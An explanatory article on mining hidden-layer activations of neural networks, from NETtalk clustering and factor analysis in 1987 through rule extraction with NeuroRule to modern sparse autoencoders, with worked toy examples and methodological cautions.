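# Hidden-Layer Activations of Neural Networks as Data for Knowledge Discovery

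## What it means to treat hidden activations as data

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple calculating units called neurons. The layers between the input and the output are the *hidden layers*, and the number that one hidden neuron produces for one input is an *activation*. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned can record these numbers for many inputs, arrange them in a table and analyse the table with statistics and data mining. Researchers have done this since 1987. In early work, they grouped the activations of NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden neurons that learned to pronounce English text. Since 2022, many have trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

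Hidden layers are called "hidden" because the training data doesn't specify what they should do. Each training example pairs an input with the output it should produce, and the learning algorithm finds a use for the layers in between without recording what that use is. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of tools for displaying networks, observes that neurons "can be a source of data to investigate". In *DeepBase*, a system for testing hypotheses about hidden neurons, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) call such inspection "fundamentally a data mining procedure". If they are right, inspecting neurons carries the risks of data mining as well as sharing its methods.

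### From an input to a row of numbers

A neuron calculates in two steps. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Then it passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the hidden layers would add nothing. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and the analyst then freezes them so that every input passes through the same network.

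Imagine pictures of only four pixels, two above two, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A hidden layer has three neurons, all with a bias of −0.5. Neuron 1 adds the two top pixels and subtracts the two bottom ones. Neuron 2 adds all four. Neuron 3 adds the two left pixels and subtracts the two right ones. For a picture with a bright top row and a dark bottom row, neuron 1 arrives at 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and passes that on, while neuron 3 arrives at −0.5 and passes on zero. Four pictures yield this table:

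| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row bright | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Left column bright | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dim grey (every pixel 0.2) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

This is an *activation matrix*. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, define it formally. If N inputs pass through the network as far as some layer with D neurons, the result is a matrix R with N rows and D columns. Row i holds everything the layer produced for input i, and column j holds everything neuron j produced across all the inputs. (Some researchers lay the table on its side, with a row for each neuron.)

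Many analyses simplify the table further by cutting each entry to on or off, 1 for an activation above zero and 0 otherwise:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row bright | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left column bright | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dim grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cut records which neurons fired but not how strongly. The dim grey picture and the white one are the two rows farthest apart in the raw table, but they are identical in the cut table. Neuron 2's activation rises with total brightness, but its column is now all ones, so it no longer distinguishes any of the pictures. Using each column's average as the threshold instead (1.7 for neuron 2) would leave that neuron on only for the white picture.

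In real networks, reducing activations to on or off can discard surprisingly little useful information. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) describes an experiment that set every positive response of an image network to 1 and every other response to 0, then fed the result to a simple linear classifier. Performance at classifying images and at locating objects in them dropped negligibly. The experiment shows that the on/off pattern holds most of what such a classifier needs. It does not show whether the network's own later layers could do without the magnitudes, because only the classifier was trained on the on/off values.

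Researchers still use tables that record each activation only as on or off. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one for a layer of 2,048 neurons and about two million inputs, which contains some four billion ones and zeros. It presents the table as a basis for finding neurons that are always on or always off and pairs of neurons that behave alike. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers rules from activations, can state those rules as on/off conditions, among other forms.

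### The steps of knowledge discovery

The term "knowledge discovery in databases" was in use well before anyone had tables of this size from a network. In *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996) described the process as selecting, preprocessing and transforming data, mining it for patterns, and interpreting and evaluating the results. The patterns should hold for new data and be novel, potentially useful and understandable. Data mining is the step in which an algorithm enumerates patterns, and they warned that running it blindly easily produces meaningless ones. Each step has a counterpart in the study of activations, and at each one the analyst makes a decision that shapes the result.

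*Selection* means choosing the inputs and the place in the network to record. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe both choices for a large collection of sparse autoencoders they trained on Gemma 3, a family of Google language models. For the base models, they ran text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. For the chat versions, they took users' prompts from public collections and had the models write the replies. They recorded activations at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another; the output of the sublayer that then processes each word position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both contribute. Each place gives a different table for the same text.

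When selecting activations, the analyst also decides what each row represents. In the four-pixel example, a row is a picture. For a language network, it is usually a word, a character or part of a word, read in the context of the preceding text. An image network typically applies the same neuron at many places in the picture, so the analyst must decide whether each place becomes a row or another column.

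*Preprocessing* mostly concerns scale. Suppose that neuron 2 produced values ten times as large, and that the next layer gave them a tenth of the weight. The network's output would not change, but neuron 2 would now dominate any distance measured between rows. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019), which follows hidden neurons through training, makes this argument against relying on raw differences in activation. It adds that in practice the biases, which contribute a fixed amount to each neuron, account for most of the variation among neurons. It therefore converts each neuron's activations to z-scores by subtracting the neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The drawback is that a neuron that barely varies then counts as much as one that varies widely. McDougall and colleagues had activation vectors whose overall size differed by orders of magnitude between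 layers and places. They divided all the vectors from one place by a single number, which makes places comparable and preserves the proportions between neurons.

*Transformation* replaces the columns or rows with others that are easier to search. The on/off cut is one example. *ActiVis* (2017), a visual tool for exploring large networks, can also reduce a row of many numbers to a point on a two-dimensional map or merge rows into groups. In one demonstration, with 5,500 questions in six categories, a single row can represent a whole subset of the questions.

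At the *mining* step, the analyst picks an algorithm. Fayyad and colleagues distinguish verification, in which the system tests a user's hypothesis, from discovery, in which the system looks for patterns on its own. Sellam and colleagues built a verification system for activations. The user writes a small function that marks what the network may have learned to detect, for instance a 1 for each letter of the keyword SELECT in a database query and a 0 for every other character. The system then scores how closely each neuron, or a group of neurons together, follows those marks. For discovery, Fischer, Olah and Vreeken (2021) search for rules that link sets of neurons in different layers, without using any labels, in *What’s in the Box?*. Discovery cannot examine every possible group of neurons. As *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive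 Reasoning* (2023) points out, a layer of only 64 neurons already has about 2⁶⁴ possible groups, or around 18 billion billion.

*Interpretation and evaluation* come last, when researchers have to name what they found. A *concept* is a property that a person can state in words and that an input has or lacks, such as "brighter at the top than at the bottom". A *feature* is a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or an entry in a learned dictionary that a researcher proposes as a meaningful unit of the activations. Neuron 1 is a candidate feature. Saying that it detects brightness at the top links it to a concept, and that claim can be false even when the feature is real. McDougall and colleagues call the directions that their autoencoders learn "latents", to distinguish them from the conceptual features that researchers suppose the network to have.

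Researchers are prone to wishful thinking when they name what a neuron responds to. Sellam and colleagues plotted four neurons of a network that completes database queries. One seemed to dip at every space, and another seemed to rise inside the words FROM and "table". They dismissed these readings as guesses from one short string. Formal scores remove some of the guesswork, but scoring many neurons against many hypotheses produces false positives. Sellam and colleagues note that an analysis can easily involve more than 100,000 pairs of neurons and hypotheses. Even if none of 100,000 pairs had a real connection, about 5,000 would pass a test at the usual five per cent threshold.

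They check for chance correlations by varying the input. In the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty", the activation of a neuron that detects conjunctions should change little when "or" replaces "and", and more when "chicken" does. If, over many such replacements, both kinds change the activation equally, the high score was probably an accident. The test works only for concepts that someone has thought of and can swap in and out of a sentence.

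### How this table differs from an ordinary one

Unlike a hospital, whose records are limited to the patients it has treated, an analyst studying activations can generate as many rows of data as they want by running more pictures through the network, and these rows have no measurement error. The analyst can therefore test a pattern that seems to hold on new data immediately. For example, neurons 1 and 3 are never on together in the four rows above, but this pattern fails for a fifth picture, bright only in the top left pixel, which gives both neurons an activation of 0.5.

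The practical limit is storage. Sellam and colleagues report that the activations of 128 neurons over a text of 6.2 million characters take up 3.1 gigabytes, which fits in a computer's memory. *DeepEverest* (2021), which presents a system for answering database-style queries about activations, reports that all the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image network, take up 1.35 terabytes for 10,000 images, or about 135 megabytes per image. Recomputing each activation when a query needs it avoids this storage but is extremely slow, so the system compromises between storing and recomputing activations. The announcement that accompanied the technical paper for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce the collection.

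The columns in a table of hidden activations have no meaning chosen in advance, unlike columns such as "age" and "blood pressure" in a hospital's table. Each column is a neuron, and the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If neurons 1 and 3 swap places, along with all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. Klabunde and colleagues contrast this with the output layer, where two networks' outputs are directly comparable because each column has a fixed meaning, such as the score for "dog".

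Researchers disagree about how far this arbitrariness extends. Everyone accepts that reordering the columns changes nothing of substance. According to the survey, Raghu and colleagues proposed that two tables are also equivalent whenever some invertible linear mixing of columns turns one into the other, because the next layer, which itself forms weighted sums, could undo the mixing. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such mixtures do not all affect training in the same way. They added that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs in the table, this criterion makes all tables of full rank equivalent, whatever the networks have learned. They preferred to allow only rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between rows. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to interpret individual columns, because under either proposal there is no more reason to treat a single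 neuron as a meaningful unit than any other direction.

Being able to generate rows also has a drawback, because the analyst's choice of inputs shapes the data. If all four pictures had been bright somewhere in the top row, neuron 3 might have looked like a detector of something quite different. The same effect occurs beyond toy examples. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training dataset, even though the network under study stays the same.

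The last difference is that the analyst can still change the system that produced the table, which is not possible with most databases. In an *intervention*, the analyst changes an activation or a weight inside the network and measures the effect on the output. In an example from Google DeepMind, a chatbot normally answers a personal question by explaining that it is a language model without feelings or preferences. When a set of "pirate" features is switched on, it talks about plundering for treasure instead. Changing "and" to "chicken" in the input is a different kind of test because it leaves the network unchanged.

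Interventions matter because a neuron's column can track a concept perfectly even if the neuron has no influence on the output. Suppose the output of the four-pixel network is a score for "lit from above", equal to neuron 1 minus neuron 3. Neuron 2 still follows total brightness, so its column correlates strongly with brightness, but setting neuron 2 to zero leaves the score unchanged for every picture. An effect on the output would also have been informative, but less conclusive than it may appear, because an artificial change can push a network into a state that no real input would produce. Its behavior in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally operates.

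### What a pattern may describe

The rule about neurons 1 and 3 held for the first four pictures because none of them happened to be brightest in the top left corner. It failed on the fifth picture, which showed that the weights don't prevent the two neurons from being active together. Someone who saw only the first four rows could mistake this regularity in the inputs for a fact about the network's computation.

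But perhaps the pictures came from a camera in a room with two lamps, one overhead and one on the left, wired so that only one can be on at a time. The regularity in the inputs would then reflect a fact about the room, and someone who had never seen the room could learn something about its wiring from the activations. To confirm it, they would have to check the room or find other evidence, because no amount of data from the same camera would show whether the lamps were never on together because of the wiring or because of the habits of whoever uses the switch.

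The threshold, rather than the network, the pictures or any room, makes the dim grey and white pictures identical in the cut table. The appropriate control for this sort of pattern is a *null baseline*, the same analysis run on random or scrambled material. Long before anyone mined activations at scale, Fayyad and colleagues pointed out that a long enough search will find seemingly significant patterns even in randomly generated data.

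The Apollo Research post puts the most emphasis on the difference between "features of the activations", which help to explain the statistics of the activation table, and "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. In one of its examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but the network treats them as independent. The curve will still be visible in the activations, because they are transformed inputs, and an analyst may well mistake it for something the network has learned.

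The post also gives an example of structure that the network itself creates. Ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses a single weighted combination of them. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations matters, and the nine others at right angles to it are by-products of the calculation. The next layer's weights determine which direction matters, so an analysis of the ten columns alone gives researchers no reason to single it out. The post concludes that researchers should use other layers or the weights to learn how the network uses its activations before they decide what the features are.

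In a reply to the post, a reader defends the study of activations on different grounds. The reader argues that we can't tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe unless we know what it classifies, since the same weights could be harmless on one kind of data and dangerous on another. Findings about a network therefore need to be interpreted alongside its inputs. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, since one is a case for using more information about the network and the other for using more about the data. Structure that the network doesn't use, such as the curve, is a nuisance only to someone studying the network, and it might be a discovery for someone using the activations to learn about the world.

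## 1987 to 1994: clustering and factor analysis of small networks

In one of the earliest studies of hidden activations, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) found something like a map of the human mouth in the hidden layer of a network that had received no information about mouths. He then found much of the same map in the spelling of English words in the training data, where, as far as he knew, nobody had described it. This made it hard to distinguish what the network computed from what its inputs already contained.

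The network was NETtalk, which he had built with Terrence Sejnowski to convert English text into phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the phoneme for the middle one, using the three on either side as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, and only the unit for the current letter or punctuation mark is on. The input units feed 80 hidden neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and these feed 55 output units, one for each phoneme or special symbol. Because each phoneme had its own output unit, the correct answers contained no information about which phonemes resemble each other. After training on about 16,000 dictionary words, NETtalk got 90 per cent of the phonemes and 49 per cent of the whole words right in a test on 1,000 new words.

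The network clearly hadn't just memorised its examples, but the regularities it had learned were somewhere in its more than 20,000 weights. In very small networks, researchers could often work out what a hidden neuron did by looking at its weights and activations. That wasn't practical for a network this large, so Rosenberg used statistics.

### A tree of sounds

He ran the 1,000 new words through the network with learning switched off. For each of 48 phonemes, he averaged each hidden neuron's activation over the windows in which that phoneme was the right answer. He left out the tenth of cases that NETtalk got wrong, and reports that including them made no significant difference. This gave each phoneme a row of 80 averages, and he calculated the correlation, r, between every pair of rows. If the network had given the phonemes unrelated codes, the 48-by-48 table of correlations would have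 had ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

*Hierarchical clustering* turns such a table into a tree. It needs a dissimilarity for each pair of items, here 1 − r, and starts with every item in its own group. It joins the two most similar groups, recalculates the dissimilarities between the remaining groups, and repeats until only one is left. Suppose A and B differ by 0.1, C and D by 0.3, and every other pair by 0.8. The procedure joins A to B at 0.1, then C to D at 0.3, and finally the two pairs at 0.8. Cutting the tree anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 gives two groups. When groups have several members, the analyst must choose how to measure the dissimilarity between them. Rosenberg used the average over all pairs of members, and got similar results using the two members farthest apart.

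The deepest division in his tree separated vowels from consonants, with two sounds on the wrong side. The vowels then split by tongue position, first into front vowels, such as those in "beat" and "bet", and back vowels, such as those in "boot" and "father", and then into high and low vowels within each group. The consonants instead grouped by the letters that usually spell them. For example, the opening sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" formed one group, and the letter "t" can stand for each of them.

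### Three factors for ten vowels

A tree puts each sound on a branch. *Factor analysis* describes it by its position on a few continuous scales instead. The first stage is *principal component analysis*, which looks for the weighted combinations of variables that capture as much of the variation as possible. If S is the table of correlations between the variables, the components are the lists of weights v that satisfy

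S v = λ v

where λ is the amount of variance that the combination captures. For two variables with a correlation of 0.8, the components are their sum, with λ = 1.8, and their difference, with λ = 0.2. The sum alone therefore carries 90 per cent of the variance, and an analyst could drop the difference at little cost. Each component is uncorrelated with the ones before it.

Components are often hard to interpret, so in the second stage the analyst rotates the few that are worth keeping. Rosenberg used varimax, which keeps the components at right angles and rotates them until each variable correlates strongly with only a few of them and weakly with the rest. The rotated components are called factors, and their correlations with the original variables are called loadings. In his analysis the vowels were the variables and the 80 neurons were the observations, so his factors group vowels rather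 than neurons.

He chose ten vowels, leaving out diphthongs such as the one in "bite" because the tongue moves while a speaker pronounces them. Three factors explained 68 per cent of the variance. The low vowels in "caught", "father" and "bat" had the highest loadings on the first, between 0.75 and 0.81. The vowels of "boot" and "book" had loadings of about 0.9 on the second, which he read as backness. Those of "beat" and "bit" had the highest loadings on the third, which he read as frontness, although the unstressed vowel of "women", which is not a front vowel, also loaded on it at 0.68. He notes that statisticians generally consider loadings below 0.55 unreliable, and two of the ten vowels, those in "bun" and "bet", had no loading above that level.

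To test his interpretation, he used linear regression to predict standard values for each vowel's place of articulation (how far forward the tongue is) and tongue height from the three loadings. The predictions correlated with the true values at r = 0.96 for both. But each regression fitted three weights and a constant to only ten vowels. With so few points, three columns of random numbers would explain a third of the variance on average. The real fits explained 92 per cent and were statistically significant, so chance is a poor explanation. Still, the evidence comes from ten vowels in a single network, and he named the factors after seeing them.

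Rosenberg also checked the vowel similarities against NETtalk's mistakes, since the network should more often confuse vowels that produce similar activations. He tabulated how often NETtalk produced each phoneme in place of each other phoneme. It mostly mistook vowels for other vowels, and more often for those with a similar tongue position. This agreement did not come from reusing the same data, because he had excluded the errors from his average activations. The consonant errors revealed little, since the network rarely confused consonants apart from four pairs. A factor analysis of the vowel errors gave weaker fits, 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height, and both narrowly missed significance.

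### Back to the dictionary

He then asked why a network trained only on letters and phoneme labels should arrange vowels by tongue position. The answer had to lie in how English spells them. He went through the 20,000 words of the dictionary and counted how often each of the ten vowels corresponded to each letter. Six of his rows show the pattern:

| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
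| "beat" | 0% | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 0% | 39.1% |
| "bit" | 2.1% | 17.9% | 76.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| "boot" | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 45.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| "book" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| "father" | 32.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| "caught" | 42.4% | 0% | 0% | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

The vowels of "boot" and "book", both high and at the back of the mouth, share the letters "o" and "u". The two high front vowels share "e", "i" and "y". He put the spelling table through the same factor analysis and regression as the activations:

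| Data on the ten vowels | Factors | Fit to place (r) | Fit to height (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| NETtalk's errors | 4 | 0.87, not significant | 0.85, not significant |
| Spelling in the dictionary | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79, not significant |

For place, the letter counts did almost as well as the hidden layer. (Rosenberg reports a p-value below 0.001 for this fit, but his F statistic of 12.98, with 4 and 5 degrees of freedom, gives about 0.0075, which is still significant.) The evidence for height is weak, since four columns of random numbers would average an r of about 0.67. Rosenberg concluded that vowels made in similar ways have similar spellings, and suggested that this helps people guess how to spell a word by sounding it out.

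The study is a model case because its claim about English no longer depends on NETtalk. The idea for the count came from the activations, but anyone with the dictionary can repeat it. The count covers only ten vowels, and because each word appears in the dictionary once, it describes the vocabulary rather than ordinary running text.

The same discovery weakens the claim about the network. Two vowels with the same spellings switch on the same input units, so they tend to produce similar averages whatever the weights. Even an untrained NETtalk might show part of the map, which would make it the natural null baseline, but Rosenberg doesn't report one. The better fit for height in the hidden layer could mean that training added something, because height may depend on combinations of letters that a count of single letters misses. He therefore predicted that a network receiving only one letter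 at a time would have more trouble with height than with place.

### How much depends on the analyst

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, clustered the hidden activations of a different version of NETtalk and got nearly the opposite arrangement. Vowels and consonants again separated completely, but within those groups the vowels clustered by letter, while the consonants clustered more by similarity of sound. This version's output units encoded 21 articulatory features, such as voicing and vowel height, so the training targets described how speakers produce each sound. The network had learned the 1,000 most common English words, and each row of the table represented one of 79 letter-sound pairs instead of a phoneme. The distance measure also differed, and any of these choices could have produced the reversal. A claim such as "the network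 organises vowels by tongue position" is therefore incomplete without the output code and what the analyst averaged.

Their most interesting result came from repeating the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. They couldn't match individual neurons across the networks by function, and the trained weights were completely different, but the trees agreed apart from some details. They took this as a sign that the stable properties of a network lie in groups of neurons. The agreement is good evidence that the trees don't depend on one particular set of starting weights, but it doesn't show that the networks computed in the same way. All three had the same training data, and structure in that data would produce the same agreement.

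Sonar data raised a similar difficulty. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski extended the method from symbols to physical measurements by analysing the hidden neurons of a network that had learned to distinguish the echoes of a metal cylinter from those of a rock. Their best networks classified about 90 per cent of new echoes correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no hidden layer and gives each echo the label of the most similar known one, was correct for 82.7 per cent. Much of the difference between rock and cylinder was thus already present in the distances between inputs, so learning would only partly explain a clear separation of the two in the hidden layer. Three trained listeners scored between 88 and 97 per cent, but they may have used details of the raw sound that the processed data had lost.

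### Words without any built-in similarity

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict each next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, built from a 29-word vocabulary. Each word had its own input unit, so the inputs did not encode any similarity between words, and "cat" was no closer to "mouse" than to "smash". At each step the network also received a copy of its previous hidden activations, which gave it a memory of the preceding words. This design is called a simple recurrent network.

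After training, Elman recorded the 150 hidden activations for each of about 27,500 words in the stream, averaged them for each vocabulary word and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, and split verbs according to whether they take a direct object. Nouns split into animate and inanimate, with humans and animals separated among the animate nouns, and groups for breakable and edible things among the inanimate ones. The words were unlabelled, so the network must have learned these categories from word order. But the sentences came from a program that filled templates such as "human, eating verb, food", and the clustering largely recovered the categories that Elman had written into the program. Because the right answer was known, this was a good test of the method, but it wasn't a discovery about English.

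Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging might create such a tree even without learning. Hidden activations in a recurrent network depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow the same kinds of words, so averaging over contexts would pull "cat" and "mouse" together. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,500 unaveraged patterns, and he got the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch. This rules out averaging as the source of the tree, but it doesn't show how much of the tree an untrained network would produce, since the preceding words affect the individual patterns too.

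Another of Elman's experiments shows how strong the effect of context is. He replaced "man" with a made-up word, "zog", throughout a new set of sentences and ran the network on them without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. Elman compares this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from its surroundings. But the network had never been trained on "zog", so the word's position can only have come from the words around it, the mechanism Plate had described.

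Averages also hide the information a network retains within a sentence. In Elman's data, occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence tended to cluster together, as did those at the end, and "girl" followed the same pattern. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their clusters reflected the whole path through the grammar so far, to the extent that it mattered for predicting the next symbol, and averaging by symbol would have erased this information.

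### Trees without groups

A clustering program always draws a tree, even when the data contain no groups. If A, B, C and D from the earlier example all differed from one another by almost exactly 0.8, the program would still join them in an order determined by tiny differences. Only the heights of the joins would show that there were no groups.

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria studied a successor to NETtalk that had 300 hidden neurons and pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. A tree of 65 average hidden activations, one for each common pairing of letter and sound, looked sensible. But the underlying distances were nearly uniform, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and he remarks that clustering such points hardly makes sense. Trees of individual words were misleading. They placed "pint" with "tint" and "give"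 with "gibe", as if the network had learned the spelling rules but not the exceptions, although it pronounced all four words correctly. Some averages were also unrepresentative. For words with "o", the averages for different sounds were closer to each other than to the words they represented.

Principal components had the same trouble with exceptions. The first two separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but the first three together accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot left out most of what distinguished one word from another. Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates groups the analyst specifies. With 160 words, it perfectly separated the long "i" of "pint" from the short "i" of "give". It did just as well when he assigned the words to two groups at random, because 300 neurons give more than enough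 freedom to separate 160 points into any two groups. With all 511 words, the separation score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction still failed on new words that the network itself pronounced correctly.

He explains that the network does not use distances between hidden patterns. Only differences that affect the output units' weighted sums can change its answer. When he plotted words by these sums, "pint" fell on the correct side of the boundary, though close to it.

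### Weighting activations by their connections

*Contribution analysis*, which Sanger introduced in 1989, builds the outgoing weights into the table itself. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, define it, each entry is a product:

contribution = outgoing weight × activation × sign of the correct output

The sign is +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off, so a positive contribution pushes the output toward the right answer. A neuron contributes little if either its activation or its weight is small, even if the other is large. In the four-pixel network, the score for "lit from above" was neuron 1 minus neuron 3. When a picture has a bright top row, neurons 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1.5, but neuron 1 contributes 1.5 and neuron 2 contributes nothing because it isn't part of the score.

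The resulting table is larger, with an entry for every combination of input, hidden neuron and output unit. Sanger, working with a small version of NETtalk, divided the table into slices and applied principal component analysis to each. A slice for one output unit shows how the hidden neurons jointly produce its output, and a slice for one hidden neuron shows which output units it contributes to.

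Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks in which some connections bypass the hidden layers, so that hidden activations show only part of how the network produces its output. They trained three such networks to add two numbers and compare the sum with a third. In all three, the contributions fell into clusters for "greater", "less" and "equal". This result is less surprising because the sign term had already put the correct answer into the data. They recognised the problem in another task, deciding which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on, where multiplying by the sign seemed to hide part of how the networks told the spirals apart. Without the sign, however, the analyst can no longer see which contributions help and which hinder.

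Contributions also measure how much a single neuron matters. In a different, simple model, Bullinaria counted the inputs for which removing one contribution would reverse the sign of an output unit's total. This was true of every input in networks with the fewest neurons that could do the task, but of none in networks with more than 150 hidden neurons. This makes it harder to explain a large network one neuron at a time, or to reduce it to short if-then rules about individual neurons.

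## 1995 to 2016: turning activations into if-then rules

In the 1990s, database researchers seldom used neural networks to analyse data, although networks predicted better than the alternatives on some problems. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) attributes their limited use to slow training and models that people couldn't understand. A trained network gave a prediction for each record, but no rule that an analyst could check or store. The usual alternative was a decision tree, a branching series of tests such as "is the salary below 100,000?", which converts directly into if-then rules. An analyst can compare a rule with what they already know, store it, and run it as a database query. *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) adds that a rule usually involves only a few attributes, so a database can index those and find the matching records quickly.

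For a very small network, the rules can be worked out by arithmetic. Craven and Shavlik give the example of a single neuron with five yes-or-no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9, which switches on when its sum is above zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and inputs 3 and 4 can't lower it, so the rule "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then on" always holds. Without "not 5", the rule would fail because the sum could fall to −3. Two more rules, "if 1 and 2 and 3, then on" and "if 1 and 3 and not 5, then on", complete an exact description of the neuron. Hidden layers make this much harder because their activations vary continuously and each one depends on many inputs.

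### NeuroRule, step by step

Lu and colleagues dealt with the hidden layer by shrinking it and then rounding its activations to a few values. Their worked example uses invented records of people with nine attributes, including salary, commission, age and the make of their car. A person belongs to Group A if they are

- under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000,
- 40 to 59 and earn 75,000 to 125,000, or
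- 60 or over and earn 25,000 to 75,000.

Everyone else belongs to Group B. The network saw 1,000 labelled records but not this definition.

The researchers turned the attributes into 86 yes-or-no inputs, such as "is the salary at least 50,000?", and added a constant input for the bias. The network had four hidden neurons and two outputs, one per group. During training, a penalty pulled the weights towards zero, so that many links would end up too weak to matter.

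The pruning procedure removes a link from an input to a hidden neuron when its weight, multiplied by the largest weight leading out of that neuron, is close to zero. It then retrains the network and repeats, as long as accuracy stays above 90 per cent. Pruning reduced the network from a reported 386 links to 17, although a network with 87 inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs should start with 356. The remaining links connected seven inputs, three hidden neurons and the two outputs, and the pruned network classified 96.3 per cent of the training records correctly.

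Each hidden neuron could still take any value from −1 to 1, so NeuroRule groups these values into clusters. It works on one column of the activation matrix, and so one neuron, at a time, whereas Rosenberg's trees compared sounds across all 80 neurons of NETtalk. The first record's activation starts a cluster. Each later activation joins the nearest cluster if it lies within a set distance, here 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. Each cluster's average then replaces the activations in it. Neuron 1 ended up with the values −1, 0 and 1, neuron 2 with 0 and 1, and neuron 3 with −1, 0.24 and 1.

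To check the clustering, the procedure runs the network again with the rounded activations. If accuracy falls too far, it reduces the distance and clusters again. In the example, a distance of 0.6 was small enough on the first attempt.

*From hidden values to outputs.* Three, two and three values allow only 18 combinations, so the researchers could work out the output for each. Five gave Group A:

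| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output for Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The other 13 gave outputs of 0.18 or less. The first three rows reduce to one rule, "if neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 3 is −1, then Group A", because neuron 1 makes no difference there. The last two rows need a rule each.

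Pruning had left each hidden neuron with two to five inputs, so rules for computing its value from those inputs were also easy to find. Neuron 2 is 0 when the salary is below 100,000 and the person is under 40. Neuron 3 is −1 when there is no commission, or when the salary is at least 25,000 and the person is at least 60.

*Joining.* Substituting these conditions into the first hidden rule gives two candidates. One describes people under 40 who earn less than 100,000 and receive no commission. The other requires someone to be both under 40 and at least 60, so the researchers discarded it. The other two hidden rules yielded three more, for a total of four:

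1. Salary below 100,000, no commission, under 40.
2. Salary of at least 25,000, some commission, 60 or over.
3. Salary below 125,000, no commission, 40 to 59.
4. Salary from 50,000 to 100,000, under 40.

Anyone who fits none of them goes into Group B.

The rules mention commission, although the definition of Group A does not, because the program that generated the records gave a commission to everyone earning less than 75,000 and to no one else. On records generated this way, having no commission is equivalent to earning at least 75,000, so the rules match the definition exactly. They would fail on records without this pattern. For example, a 50-year-old who earns 90,000 and receives a commission belongs to Group A by the definition, but the rules would put them in Group B. As with Rosenberg's vowels, part of what the analyst finds in the hidden layer is a regularity in the inputs, which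 the analyst can recognize only by knowing how the records were produced.

C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, needed 18 rules for the same problem, some of which referred to house values and loans. NeuroRule's advantage was brevity more than accuracy. Lu and colleagues write that extracted rules usually make fewer errors than those from decision trees, but in their own tests the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three of eight problems, equal on one and less accurate on four. They left out two further problems because nearly all the records fell into one group. For another problem, which also depended on education, NeuroRule produced five rules. Two were correct for every one of the 10,000 test records they applied to, and the weakest was correct for 78 per cent.

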